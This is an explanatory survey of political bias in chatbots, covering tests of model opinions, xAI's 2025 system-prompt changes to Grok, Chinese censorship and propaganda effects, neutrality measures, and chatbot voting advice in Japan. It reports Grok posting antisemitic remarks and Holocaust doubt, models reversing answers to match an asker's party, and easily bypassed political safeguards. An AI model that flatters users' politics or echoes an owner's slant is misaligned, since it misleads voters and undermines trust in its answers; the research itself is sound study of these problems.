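| Barmettler | Votes on 48 referendums | No to nearly everything |

Grok's maker changed it between tests, so some of these differences may reflect real changes in the model. But the *Washington Post* and Forum AI both tested it in 2026 and reached opposite results. A claim that Grok is left-wing or right-wing means little unless the reader knows which test it is based on.

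### Four tests of an opinion

People who hold an opinion usually give the same answer when the question is reworded, and they don't give up the opinion just because someone disapproves. It fits reasonably well with their other opinions and affects what they do. None of these four traits is strictly necessary, since people contradict themselves and fail to act on what they believe, but someone who showed none of them would hardly have an opinion.

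In the Stanford and Dartmouth study, for example, one answer from a model made by Alibaba was that the United States should abolish the death penalty because it gives people no second chance and because human life is valuable even when someone has done something terrible.

To check stability, a researcher could ask whether murderers should ever face execution, or whether a state without the death penalty should bring it back. Aldahoul and colleagues tested rewording on 92 survey questions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for answers that match by chance:

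kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Among the 33 models that answered at least half of the questions under every wording, kappa averaged about 0.7. If chance would produce the same answer half the time, this means that a model gave the same answer to about 85% of the questions when the wording changed. The Alibaba model would therefore probably still favour abolition if the question were reworded. Changing the language may matter more. In Barmettler's experiment, GPT-5.4 voted the same way in all four Swiss national languages on 97.9% of the referendums, but Mistral's model did so on only half.

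A chatbot's refusal to take a side can be equally unstable. Gemini declined to vote on 98% of the referendums when given the short German summary, but on only 13% when given the full text. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* reports that safeguards against taking political positions were easy to get around in most of the seven chatbots it tested.

A researcher could test how firmly a chatbot holds a view on the death penalty by arguing that executions deter murder, or by giving no argument and claiming to be a conservative Republican. Good evidence might change a person's considered opinion, but the claim about party should not. Models seem to do nearly the opposite. Barmettler cites work by Kabir and colleagues in which models kept their original position on up to 95% of topics when someone argued with them. In Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, a single phrase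 about the asker's party reversed many answers. Nobody has put both kinds of pressure on the same models with the same questions, so differences in method could explain part of the contrast.

Whether a model's political views are coherent depends on the reasons it gives for them. If the death penalty is wrong because it allows no second chance, then life imprisonment without parole seems wrong for the same reason. A model that accepted life without parole would have to explain the difference, for instance by pointing out that a court can still release a prisoner who is later found innocent. If it only repeated that fairness requires abolition, its view probably didn't depend on the reason it first gave.

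Aldahoul and colleagues measured a simpler kind of coherence. They scored each conservative answer +1 and each liberal answer −1, and calculated the variance of a model's 46 answers. If p is the share of liberal answers, then

variance = 4p(1 − p)

Models averaged 0.60, which corresponds to about 82% of answers on one side. The median voter scored 0.79, or about 73% on one side, and strong partisans scored 0.61. By this measure, the models are as consistent as strong partisans. But it measures agreement with a party rather than good reasoning, so a Catholic who opposes both abortion and the death penalty for the same reason would count as inconsistent.

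Post-training seems to produce much of the consistency in chatbots' political opinions. In three model families, the base versions were at least as inconsistent as the median voter, and most were near the political centre. The post-trained versions were further left and about as consistent as strong partisans.

To test whether the model's stated opinion affects what it does, the researcher might have the Alibaba model help one user write a speech for abolishing the death penalty and another write a speech against it, then compare the quality. The researcher might also have the model sort letters to a governor about a prisoner's sentence, without mentioning its earlier answers on the death penalty. Existing experiments suggest only a loose connection between answers and behaviour. Answers to Barmettler's questionnaire did not predict votes, and in Aldahoul and colleagues' persuasion experiment,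 a model's survey answers did not predict which side its ordinary chats would favour.

On this evidence, the Alibaba model would probably pass the wording test, fail the test that changes the asker's politics, and get mixed results on coherence and action, so whether it has an opinion depends on how the term is defined.

### Role play, dispositions and representations

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds (2023), in *Role Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a chatbot is best understood as playing a character. They compare it to a player of twenty questions who has not chosen an object in advance. The player makes each answer consistent with the earlier ones, and at the end names an object that fits them all. With a different random choice, the same conversation could have ended with another object. Similarly, a model could continue a conversation as any of many characters,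 and each exchange narrows the range. On this view, an opinion the chatbot expresses belongs to the character, and the underlying model need not hold it.

This account easily explains the reversal in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, because the word "Republican" makes a different character more likely. Khetan and Khetan similarly write that a model has no beliefs of its own and mirrors patterns in human language.

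But the comparison with an undecided player fits the standard chatbot less well. When Törnberg and Schimmel repeated their questions with the usual amount of randomness, most answers stayed the same. Post-training seems to make one character far more likely than the others. If that character appears in nearly every conversation, opposes the death penalty in most of them and affects what millions of people read, its political position matters just as much if we call it a role. The word "role" is still useful as a warning that another prompt can bring out another character.

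Other philosophers, including Eric Schwitzgebel, identify belief with dispositions, meaning what someone would say, do and feel in various circumstances. Someone who believes that the death penalty is wrong tends to say so, votes accordingly, feels dismay at an execution and is surprised when a friend defends it. A person can have some of these dispositions without others, and then neither "she believes it" nor "she doesn't" is quite accurate. Chatbots fit this in-between category fairly well, because they have many of the verbal dispositions but few opportunities to act, and no one has established that they have feelings.

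The dispositional view has more trouble with answers that change depending on who asks. People also adjust what they say to their company, and we call them tactful or dishonest because they still think something else in private. A chatbot has no obvious equivalent of private thought, since everything it writes responds to some prompt. If it argues for abolishing the death penalty to Democrats and against abolishing it to Republicans, the simplest description may be that it is disposed to agree with people rather than that it has a view on the death penalty.

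Daniel Dennett offered a more permissive standard, under which a system has a belief if treating it as a rational agent with that belief is a good way to predict its behaviour. Assuming that a model is left-leaning predicts most of its answers to an unidentified asker. Once the asker mentions a party, it is more accurate to assume that the model will give the answer the asker seems to want. Neither assumption would have predicted Grok's votes in the Swiss referendums. Aldahoul and colleagues apply a similar standard when they use "ideology" as shorthand for a fairly stable pattern in a model's answers, much as political scientists infer a legislator's ideology from votes.

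Critics object that behaving as if one has beliefs is not enough to have them. Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. It might behave just like a person with opinions, yet few people would say that it had any. David Chalmers avoids the dispute by speaking of "quasi-beliefs", which a system has if an observer can interpret its behaviour as belief, whether or not it really believes anything. Quasi-beliefs are probably enough for studying influence, because a voter's reaction to a chatbot's text does not depend on whether the chatbot believes it.

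Those who side with Block usually want evidence from inside the system, because they take a belief to be an internal state that represents something as true and that the system uses when it reasons and acts. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) had several models write in the voice of American lawmakers. They found that activity in certain parts of the network predicted how liberal or conservative each lawmaker's voting record was. When they altered that activity, the text moved left or right. So the models contain something like a left-right scale that affects what they write.

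This does not mean that the models have their own position on that scale. A historian can describe a senator's views in detail without sharing them. Better evidence would be an internal state that favoured abolishing the death penalty and stayed the same while the model told a conservative user that the penalty was justified. The model would then be saying one thing while representing another. If the internal state changed along with the answer, there would be no hidden opinion for sycophancy to conceal.

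Opinions about values are harder to find in a model than factual beliefs. A researcher can look for a model's representation of truth by comparing its activity on true and false sentences, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain". There are no agreed correct answers about the death penalty, so a researcher using the same method cannot tell whether she has found the model's opinion or its estimate of what most people think.

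### Whether the preferences are real

The most ambitious claim that models have values of their own comes from Mazeika and colleagues (2025) in *Utility Engineering*. They described two outcomes at a time and made models choose, presenting each pair in both orders. Then they looked for scores that would explain the choices. In their statistical model, each outcome has an average value μ and a variance σ², which allows for some inconsistency:

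probability of choosing A over B = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) ÷ √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the difference into a probability. A value of 0 inside the brackets gives 50%, 1 gives 84% and 2 gives about 98%. No scores would fit well if a model chose at random, or if it preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

The scores fitted better as the models became more capable, and circular preferences became rare. When asked open-ended questions, the largest models also tended to pick outcomes that had scored highly in their earlier choices. On government policies, the models' preferences clustered on the left. More disturbingly, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up roughly ten American lives to save one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models develop coherent value systems as they grow, and that developers should examine and change those values directly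 instead of only correcting what the models say.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) dispute this kind of inference in *Randomness, Not Representation*, which is mainly about attempts to measure a model's cultural values with surveys. Such surveys rely on three assumptions: that the format doesn't affect the results, that a model's answers on some issues predict its answers on others, and that a prompt can reliably make it answer from a particular culture's perspective. The researchers found all three unreliable. Small changes in how they presented the options could change a model's apparent values.

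Khan and colleagues also re-examined the choices between lives, in which Mazeika and colleagues had required the model to pick one of two outcomes. With a neutral option added, GPT-4o mostly took it and no longer ranked the lives by country. A forced choice can turn a trivial tendency into a strict ranking, just as someone made to choose between two identical coins might always take the left one but would not pay extra for it.

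This undermines the claim about American and Japanese lives more than *Utility Engineering* as a whole. Chance alone would not produce rankings that are consistent across many pairs, or more consistent in more capable models. The neutral option is also an imperfect test, because post-training may have taught GPT-4o that treating lives as equal is the acceptable answer. People also give acceptable answers in surveys while behaving differently. A better test would involve decisions that require trade-offs but aren't presented as questions about values, such as how an AI system divides a limited budget among hospitals.

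Work from 2026 partly supports each side. Aldahoul and colleagues found that models mostly gave the same political answers to reworded questions. This is more stability than Khan and colleagues' results would suggest, though the two teams changed different things. Aldahoul and colleagues also found that post-training makes political answers more consistent, so the coherence that Mazeika and colleagues observed may come partly from that stage and not from size alone. But most of these answers were also forced choices. Törnberg and Schimmel made models pick an option too, and adding a few words about the asker changed many of the picks. If the models had value systems of their own, their answers should not depend so much on the asker's politics.

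## Owners and governments that set a chatbot's politics

A chatbot's political answers depend on who owns it as well as who is asking. The owner can change them within hours by rewriting the system prompt, or more slowly by retraining the model. Governments can change them by censoring models, filling the web with their own news, or refusing to buy systems whose politics they dislike. Such changes are unusually well documented for Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, because it answers users publicly on X, Musk's social network.

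### Grok's instructions in 2025

Musk wanted Grok to be an alternative to chatbots he considered left-leaning, according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, an article by Czopek (2025) for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The table lists the main changes in 2025.

| Date in 2025 | Change | What Grok then did | xAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | An instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation | Did not name Musk when users asked who spread the most misinformation | An employee who had come from OpenAI made the change, and Musk was not involved |
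| 14 May | An instruction to give a specific response on a political topic | Brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball, animals and taxes | Someone made an "unauthorized modification" |
| 4–6 July | Instructions to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims | Praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on 8 July | Outdated code had exposed Grok to extremist posts on X |
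| 9 July | A new model, Grok 4 | Searched for Musk's opinions when users asked for its own | The model tried to align its answer with the company |
| 11 July | An instruction not to trust the mainstream media blindly | Wrote that there are only two genders, having called the number "potentially infinite" on 8 July | – |
| 15 July | xAI again allowed politically incorrect claims, and told Grok to rely on independent analysis | – | The change was meant to stop Grok from copying Musk's views |

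In May, a user asked whether a baseball pitcher's reported pay was accurate, and the reply discussed the claim about South Africa without mentioning baseball. It did not simply endorse the claim, adding that South African courts had called the idea "imagined". The instruction evidently had more influence on the reply's subject than on its conclusion.

Within a day or so, Grok also wrote that it was sceptical that six million Jews were killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that this was a side effect, because the temporary prompt reportedly told Grok to doubt mainstream narratives. That wording comes from Grok's own account of its prompt, which could be fabricated. xAI responded by publishing its system prompts, requiring a review of every change and setting up a monitoring team.

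The July changes followed public complaints by Musk. In June he accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and asked X users for politically incorrect but true facts to use in training. The replies included claims that second-hand smoke does not exist and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. Fortune (2025) reported that after the update over the 4 July weekend, Grok told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. WUSF (2025), a Florida public radio station, describes a more direct intervention. After Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, one of his long-standing concerns.

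xAI removed the line about political incorrectness on 8 July, the day of the antisemitic posts, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). The next day Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". The company's later apology, which KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes, blamed code outside the language model that had been active for 16 hours and had made Grok susceptible to what X users were posting. Both could be true, because a system that copies the tone of the posts around it will also comply with a user who wants something vile.

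The apology also quoted an instruction telling Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct. Willison (2025), a software developer, noticed that this sentence appears nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. So two months after xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions, outsiders still could not rely on the published version. They also cannot check who made the February and May changes.

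Users can also get a chatbot to produce strange political posts. Some months later Grok ranked Musk above Isaac Newton and Jesus, and Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning that users had set out to provoke such answers. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants* says that users deliberately prompted some of this praise. It also says that people later wrote accusations against Musk in their own profiles and got Grok to repeat them word for word.

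### What a system prompt can change

To test how far the instructions had moved Grok, *The New York Times* asked it 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, repeating them with the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. By 11 July, more than half the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). The version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses runs without these instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*.

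A system prompt leaves the model's internal numbers as they were, so an instruction works rather like a clue about what kind of answer comes next. For a pure text predictor, probability theory gives the size of the effect:

new odds of an answer = old odds × (probability of the instruction before that answer ÷ probability of the instruction before the other answer)

Suppose a model without instructions gives the conservative answer 20% of the time, or at odds of 1 to 4, both to a question about gender and to one about road tolls. The company then instructs it to be politically incorrect. If that instruction is 12 times as likely to come before the conservative answer about gender as before the liberal one, the odds rise to 3 to 1, and the model gives the conservative answer 75% of the time. If the instruction is equally likely to come before either answer about road tolls, the model still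 gives the conservative answer to that question 20% of the time. To change the starting odds on every subject, the company would have to retrain the model.

Post-training teaches a chatbot to obey instructions, so it is not a pure text predictor, but the same limit applies to an instruction unrelated to the question. The formula does not explain why Grok's answers on social issues moved left. One guess is that an instruction to be blunt made Grok more firmly express the views its training already favoured.

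xAI seems to have other ways of changing the answers. The February instruction was gone by April, and xAI said the prompt had not changed since, but Grok still did not repeat its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump. The Decoder suspects further training or some adjustment of the output. Grok 4 is a stranger case, because nobody seems to have told it to consult Musk. By xAI's account, which Willison quotes, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinion of its own, knew that it was Grok, and so looked up what xAI or Musk had said. The fact that Musk owned it was enough to make his views relevant to the model.

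The choice of sources also matters. On 21 October 2026, the research studio Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to recommend a candidate in each of 479 American races, three times per race and with web search on. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) gives the full counts. When the models named a major-party candidate, Grok chose a Republican 91.7% of the time and GPT chose a Democrat 97.4% of the time. Each model refused in between a fifth and just over a quarter of its answers. When Convovo then turned search off and listed the candidates by name and party, Grok refused all three times in 441 races, compared with 43 for GPT.

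In a smaller run of 30 races without search, Grok made only three choices, all Democrats, according to UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats*. Tapan Parikh, the Cornell professor who leads Convovo, concluded that GPT's preference lies in the model itself, whereas Grok's depends largely on what it searches for and finds. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that, with search on, Grok cited X in 41% of its answers and a Christian conservative voter guide in 39%. But each request to Grok also contained about 1,240 tokens that the researchers could neither read nor remove, and these may have included instructions about politics or how to search.

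xAI has also made a reference work of its own. In October 2025 it launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopaedia written by Grok. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, compared it with Wikipedia and found that more than half of its articles were adapted from Wikipedia's. The rest cited sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable far more often, and the encyclopaedia as a whole contained dozens of references to the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront.

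### Detecting a hidden change

Outsiders can sometimes tell from a chatbot's answers alone that its instructions have changed. In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) asked a model the same questions several times each before and after a change. They used an embedding model to turn the answers into vectors, then measured how similar the two batches' average vectors were. Next, they shuffled each question's answers between the batches many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produced a similarity as low as the real one, they concluded that the model's behaviour had changed.

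In their political experiment, the researchers gave models hidden instructions to believe a conspiracy theory and let it influence their answers without mentioning it, then asked them questions about politics in general. In each of three models, the test detected at least 61 of 62 such changes and raised at most one false alarm among 38 unchanged pairs. With Grok 4's real, much longer system prompt, it detected all 37 changes and raised no false alarms among 13 unchanged pairs.

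The test cannot distinguish a political change from an ordinary software update, so someone still has to read the answers. An auditor who ran it every week on one topic, with the 5% threshold, should also expect about 2.6 false alarms a year (52 × 0.05). Even so, the test would have let outsiders date each of xAI's changes without having to trust the published prompts.

### Makers, countries and languages

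Few companies state their political aims as openly as Musk does, so researchers have tried to infer them from the models. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) based their study on 3,991 politically relevant people, from heads of state to activists, who were born after 1850 and had Wikipedia entries in all six official UN languages. They avoided political questionnaires because few users ask a chatbot such questions directly.

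The researchers first asked 19 models to tell them about each person, in each of the six languages the model supported. In a new conversation, they showed the model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". Claude rated its description of Edward Snowden, who leaked American surveillance secrets, as neutral. Finally, the researchers labelled the people with 61 tags, such as support for environmentalism or for nationalisation, and averaged the ratings for each tag. A model that describes environmentalists positively therefore scores high on environmentalism, even though nobody asked for its opinion.

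The models differed most along a scale from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, which accounted for 54.7% of the variation. Models answering in English, French or Spanish were nearer the progressive end. The same models rated supporters of China's government higher when answering in Chinese, and critics of the West higher when answering in Russian. Models from Western companies were relatively favourable to people associated with human rights and equality, and models from Arab countries were less so.

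Buyl and colleagues then compared Chinese models answering in Chinese with American models answering in English. The American models gave higher ratings to Hong Kong's opposition politicians and to Chinese human rights activists. The Chinese models gave higher ratings mostly to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Among the Chinese models, Alibaba's rated people who support the United States and Europe more highly than Baidu's did, perhaps because Baidu builds mainly for the Chinese market.

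The paper's title goes further than its evidence. The researchers never measured the creators' ideology, and one of them, Tijl De Bie, refers only to the views people "commonly" attribute to creators (Dolan, 2026, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*). The results for countries fit the claim well, but those for American companies fit it less well. Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok were far apart, as the claim implies, but the models of OpenAI and Anthropic resembled Grok, and few people would say that those companies share Musk's politics. The models also date from 2024, and they include an early version of Grok that predates the changes of 2025.

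The study also does not separate a maker's intentions from the text available to the maker. A company in China trains on more Chinese text, and the Chinese state controls much of what people can publish there. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 political questions to Chinese and American models on subjects where the Chinese state has a known position. DeepSeek refused to answer about a third, whereas the GPT and Llama models refused fewer than 3%. When the Chinese models did answer, they tended to be briefer and less accurate. The gap between Chinese and American models was larger than the gap between questions asked in Chinese and in English. Training text alone would not easily produce that pattern, but deliberate safeguards would. Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values".

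A government can also influence models it has no power over. In *Propaganda is Already Influencing Large Language Models*, Waight and colleagues (2025) found phrases from state-coordinated Chinese news in a large public collection of training text. When they trained a small open model further on such articles, its answers about China's government became more favourable. Commercial models, including American ones, also answered more favourably in Chinese than in English. This slant can arise without anyone at the company intending it. A developer who collects training text from the Chinese web gets a censored version of it, which may explain much of the language effect that Buyl and colleagues measured.

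### The American order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, US President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Truth-seeking requires models to answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. Ideological neutrality forbids them to favour "ideological dogmas", and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

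Under that last clause, a company could perhaps keep a slanted system prompt as long as it published it. The order also names a left-wing dogma but no right-wing one, so its definition of neutrality is also a political position.

In December 2025, the White House budget office followed with guidance telling agencies to write the two principles into contracts. Agencies must also ask suppliers for documents such as a description of the model and the rules for acceptable use, as well as a way for users to report biased answers. They had until March 2026 to change their purchasing procedures. Neither the order nor the guidance sets a test with a pass mark, so compliance depends mostly on what the supplier discloses and how the agency's buyers judge it.

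The order applies only to federal purchases, but a company that sells to the government may not want to maintain a separate model for everybody else. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies have responded by tuning their models against tests that define neutrality in different ways.

### What the companies count as neutral

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests models with pairs of requests, such as one for an argument in favour of a Democratic health policy and one for an argument in favour of the Republican policy. A model is even-handed if it helps equally well with both, with similar depth and quality of evidence. Across 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed in 95%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97%, Grok 4 in 96%, GPT-5 in 89% and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%. Anthropic also counted how often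 each model refused and how often it mentioned the opposing view. Opus 4.1 mentioned the opposing view in fewer than half of its answers.

OpenAI's test, by contrast, evaluates single answers. It uses roughly 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic phrased in five ways that range from angry liberal to angry conservative. A judge model checks each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating a political opinion as the model's own, covering one side more fully than the other, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored about 30% better than its predecessors, and that angry liberal questions made its models less objective than angry conservative ones did.

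A model that wrote equally furious replies in support of angry users on both sides could pass Anthropic's comparison but do badly on OpenAI's test, which would mark both replies down for amplifying the user's anger. Stray and colleagues object that both tests are proprietary and do not rigorously define terms such as "balance". Neither test measures what happens once an owner changes the instructions, either. Grok 4 scored 96% for even-handedness in the same year that its public version produced the answers above.

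### Neutrality as equal approval

Stray and colleagues suggest leaving the judgement to people who disagree about the issue. On a contested question, let s₁ be the average approval that an answer receives from people on one side, and s₂ the average from the other. Both run from 0 to 1. The researchers first discard any answer that another answer beats on one side without losing on the other. Those that remain form the Pareto frontier, and the neutral answer is the one on it for which

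|s₁ − s₂| is smallest

The first step is necessary because a refusal might annoy both sides equally. Such a refusal would have a gap of zero but low approval, and a better answer would displace it.

To test this, they took 200 Reddit posts about 20 American disputes, ranging from neutral questions to politically charged ones, and collected five models' ordinary answers. They also had GPT-5.4 write one answer for each side, and a balanced answer with a paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. 7,434 Americans gave their position on four of the disputes and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it.

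| Answer | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, ordinary | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, ordinary | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama, ordinary | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, conservative side only | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, liberal side only | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The balanced answer was the neutral one on 60% of the issues, and no other type was on more than 15%. Grok's ordinary answers pleased both sides about equally on average, but they reached the frontier on only one issue in twenty, because other answers pleased both sides more. Grok's answers also leaned left on some issues and right on others, and these leans cancelled out in the average, as they did in the *Washington Post*'s test. For instance, liberals preferred its answers on abortion, and conservatives preferred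 those on deportation.

People's approval was only slightly lower, by about 0.06 on average, when they read the balanced answer instead of one that took their own side. This matters commercially because a company might fear that users would leave a balanced model for one that agrees with them. But approval fell much more on some issues, by 26 points out of 100 among conservatives on abortion and by 14 among liberals on moving police funding to social services. One participant responded to a balanced answer on school vouchers by writing that there were no two sides to consider.

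Participants read one answer per issue and did not choose between models. The ratings also depend on who takes part, so a neutral answer on health care by this definition might be quite different in Sweden. Stray and colleagues see this as an advantage, since the definition fits any country, but it also means an answer can become neutral because public opinion moves.

### Whether neutrality is possible

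De Bie told Dolan that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved". The argument is that an answer of limited length has to leave things out, so someone has to decide what matters enough to include. People with different politics will decide differently. A description of Snowden can open with the secrets he leaked or the surveillance he revealed, and both openings are accurate. A longer answer can include both but must still put one first.

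That shows that no answer will strike everyone as neutral, but not that all answers are equally slanted. Every flat map of the globe distorts some distances, but some maps distort them much less than others. Fisher and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* and describe ways to approximate neutrality, including presenting a range of reasonable views, disclosing a model's bias, and making sure that people can choose among different systems.

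De Bie's first claim also seems too strong now that Stray and colleagues have written down a definition and measured answers against it. But the argument still holds in part, because somebody has to choose the definition. A chatbot could reasonably aim to help both sides equally, to give no opinion of its own, or to win equal approval from both sides, and these aims sometimes favour different answers. Choosing among them for a whole country is a political decision, and the American order shows how easily the government in power can make that decision in its own favour.

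Buyl and colleagues therefore want regulators to stop enforcing neutrality, require openness about design choices, and prevent a few companies from dominating the market. De Bie compares this with the press, which liberal democracies keep free without expecting each newspaper to be impartial. But most readers know roughly where their newspaper stands, while a chatbot's users usually cannot see its instructions, and the history of xAI's published prompts suggests that a promise of openness may not be enough. Stray and colleagues would prefer at least some systems that both sides trust, because otherwise each camp may end up with its own source of information. They do not want every system to be neutral, and Buyl and colleagues do not object to a balanced one, so the two proposals are compatible if balance is voluntary.

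### A question with an answer

Stray and colleagues deliberately chose disputes about values. Equal treatment is harder to defend when the facts favour one side. For example, *The New York Times* asked Grok whether the political left or right had been more violent in the United States since 2016. With its May system prompt, Grok would not answer "without neutral statistics". In June it told a user that right-wing violence "tends to be more deadly". Musk objected, though The Decoder says several studies support the claim. With the July prompt, Grok answered the newspaper's question by saying that the left was associated with more violent incidents.

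The last two answers do not strictly contradict each other, because one is about deaths and the other about incidents. Suppose one side carried out 10 attacks that killed 30 people, and the other carried out 15 that killed 5. Each side could truthfully say the other was worse. A good answer would give both counts and explain what they measure.

One user might ask for an essay showing that side A's violence has been deadlier, and another might ask for the same essay about side B. On these invented figures, a model could easily write the first essay honestly, but not the second. If it helped both users equally, it would have to mislead the second, but if it corrected the second user, it would look uneven in any test that rewards equal help.

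Equal approval does no better. Suppose that readers rated three answers as follows, where side A is the one whose attacks killed 30 people.

| Answer | Approval from A's supporters | Approval from B's supporters | Accurate on the invented figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the deaths, which are higher for A | 0.40 | 0.80 | Yes, but incomplete |
| Both sides have been equally violent | 0.62 | 0.62 | No |
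| Both counts, with an explanation | 0.58 | 0.60 | Yes |

The first step eliminates the third answer because both groups prefer the second. Of the remaining two, the second has the smaller gap, so the rule picks it, even though it is the only false answer. Stray and colleagues hope this will rarely happen, because each side has a reason to catch errors that favour the other. But readers must be able to recognise the errors, and participants in the British debating experiment could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were false.

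The American order requires both truth and neutrality but does not rank them. A chatbot can satisfy both here if neutrality means applying the same standard of evidence to each side. One way to check is to swap the sides' labels in the data. If side B had killed 30 people and side A 5, the chatbot should say that B's attacks were deadlier, in the same tone and with the same caveats. Grok's July answer would probably fail this check, because xAI had changed the instructions after its owner disliked a particular conclusion. The check does not settle every question, such as whether to count property damage or an attacker with confused motives. On those questions, the chatbot can fairly set out both views.

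## Chatbots as voting advisers

A chatbot can favour one party in its voting advice without its owner or any government intending it. This seems to have happened before Japan's Lower House election of 8 February 2026. The prime minister called the election four days before a 13-day campaign began, and the parties published their programmes only days before the vote. This left little time to compare eleven parties, and Japanese media reported that more voters were asking chatbots for guidance.

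### One party for left-leaning voters

For *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) asked five models in the last week of the campaign which party to vote for. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and two versions of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, one of which could search X as well as the web.

Each request came from an invented voter. In a factorial design, researchers combine every option with every other, here two genders, urban or rural homes, 11 regions and 25 policy conditions. In 24 of those conditions the voter stated a left-leaning or right-leaning opinion on one of 12 issues, and in the last the voter stated none. This makes 2 × 2 × 11 × 25 = 1,100 voters, and most models received the full set on each of seven days. Because every opinion appears equally often with every gender and region,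 its effect is essentially a difference between two shares:

effect of an opinion = share of answers naming a party when the voter states the opinion − share when the voter states none

When voters stated no opinion, three of the models named the governing, conservative Liberal Democratic Party in 41 to 50% of their answers. The other two refused more than half the time. No model named the Communist Party in more than 7.3% of answers, but stating a single left-leaning opinion could change that drastically. The table shows the effect on Communist Party recommendations, in percentage points.

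| Voter's opinion | GPT-4o Mini | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini | Grok, web only | Grok, web and X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the constitution's peace clause | +54 | +66 | +37 | +97 | +98 |
| Ban corporate donations | +34 | +85 | +88 | +98 | +100 |
| Be wary of an espionage law | +57 | +67 | +85 | +91 | +92 |
| Let married couples keep separate surnames | +9 | +48 | +44 | +28 | +46 |
| End the consumption tax on food | +5 | −7 | +6 | −2 | 0 |

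Supporting a change to the constitution had the opposite effect, raising the Liberal Democrats' share by 50 to 68 points. The voter's gender changed it by 7 points at most.

Each of the Communist Party's left-leaning positions was shared by at least one other party, so it was not the only good match for these voters. On the constitution, both the Social Democrats and Reiwa Shinsengumi, another left-wing party, agreed with it. Some of the advice was a poor match. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini became much more likely to name the Communists when a voter wanted closer cooperation with China, although the party had answered "neither" when a newspaper asked about this, and the Social Democrats were clearly in favour.

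A voter who states only one opinion will often match several parties equally well. A good adviser would list them all, but the researchers asked for a single name, so the model had to break the tie. Real voters who describe their views on ten issues would produce fewer ties and might get more varied advice.

### From blocked newspapers to the advice

Miyazaki and Hall attribute the pattern to which sources AI systems can reach. Website owners can use a small file, robots.txt, to ask automated programs not to fetch their pages. Major Japanese newspapers have done this, and in 2025 their association called on AI companies to respect these requests. The Communist Party leaves its whole website open, including its newspaper, *Shimbun Akahata*, so a model that searches for election news finds the party's pages easily. Party websites, mostly the Communists', were the main source in 42.2% of GPT-5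 Mini's answers, compared with 12.9% for national newspapers.

The researchers also had models sort 30 web addresses into news and public relations, and report that the models frequently labelled *Akahata* as news. The label has some basis, since the newspaper carries a masthead, signed editorials and ordinary news articles. But a model that treats it as independent reporting may present the party's case as fact.

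There is evidence for each step, but it does not establish that blocked newspapers caused the advice. Both versions of Grok cited national newspapers more than any other kind of source, yet often favoured the Communists most strongly. The researchers directly tested only one change of sources while keeping the model the same. They added X to Grok's search, and no party's share changed by more than 2 points.

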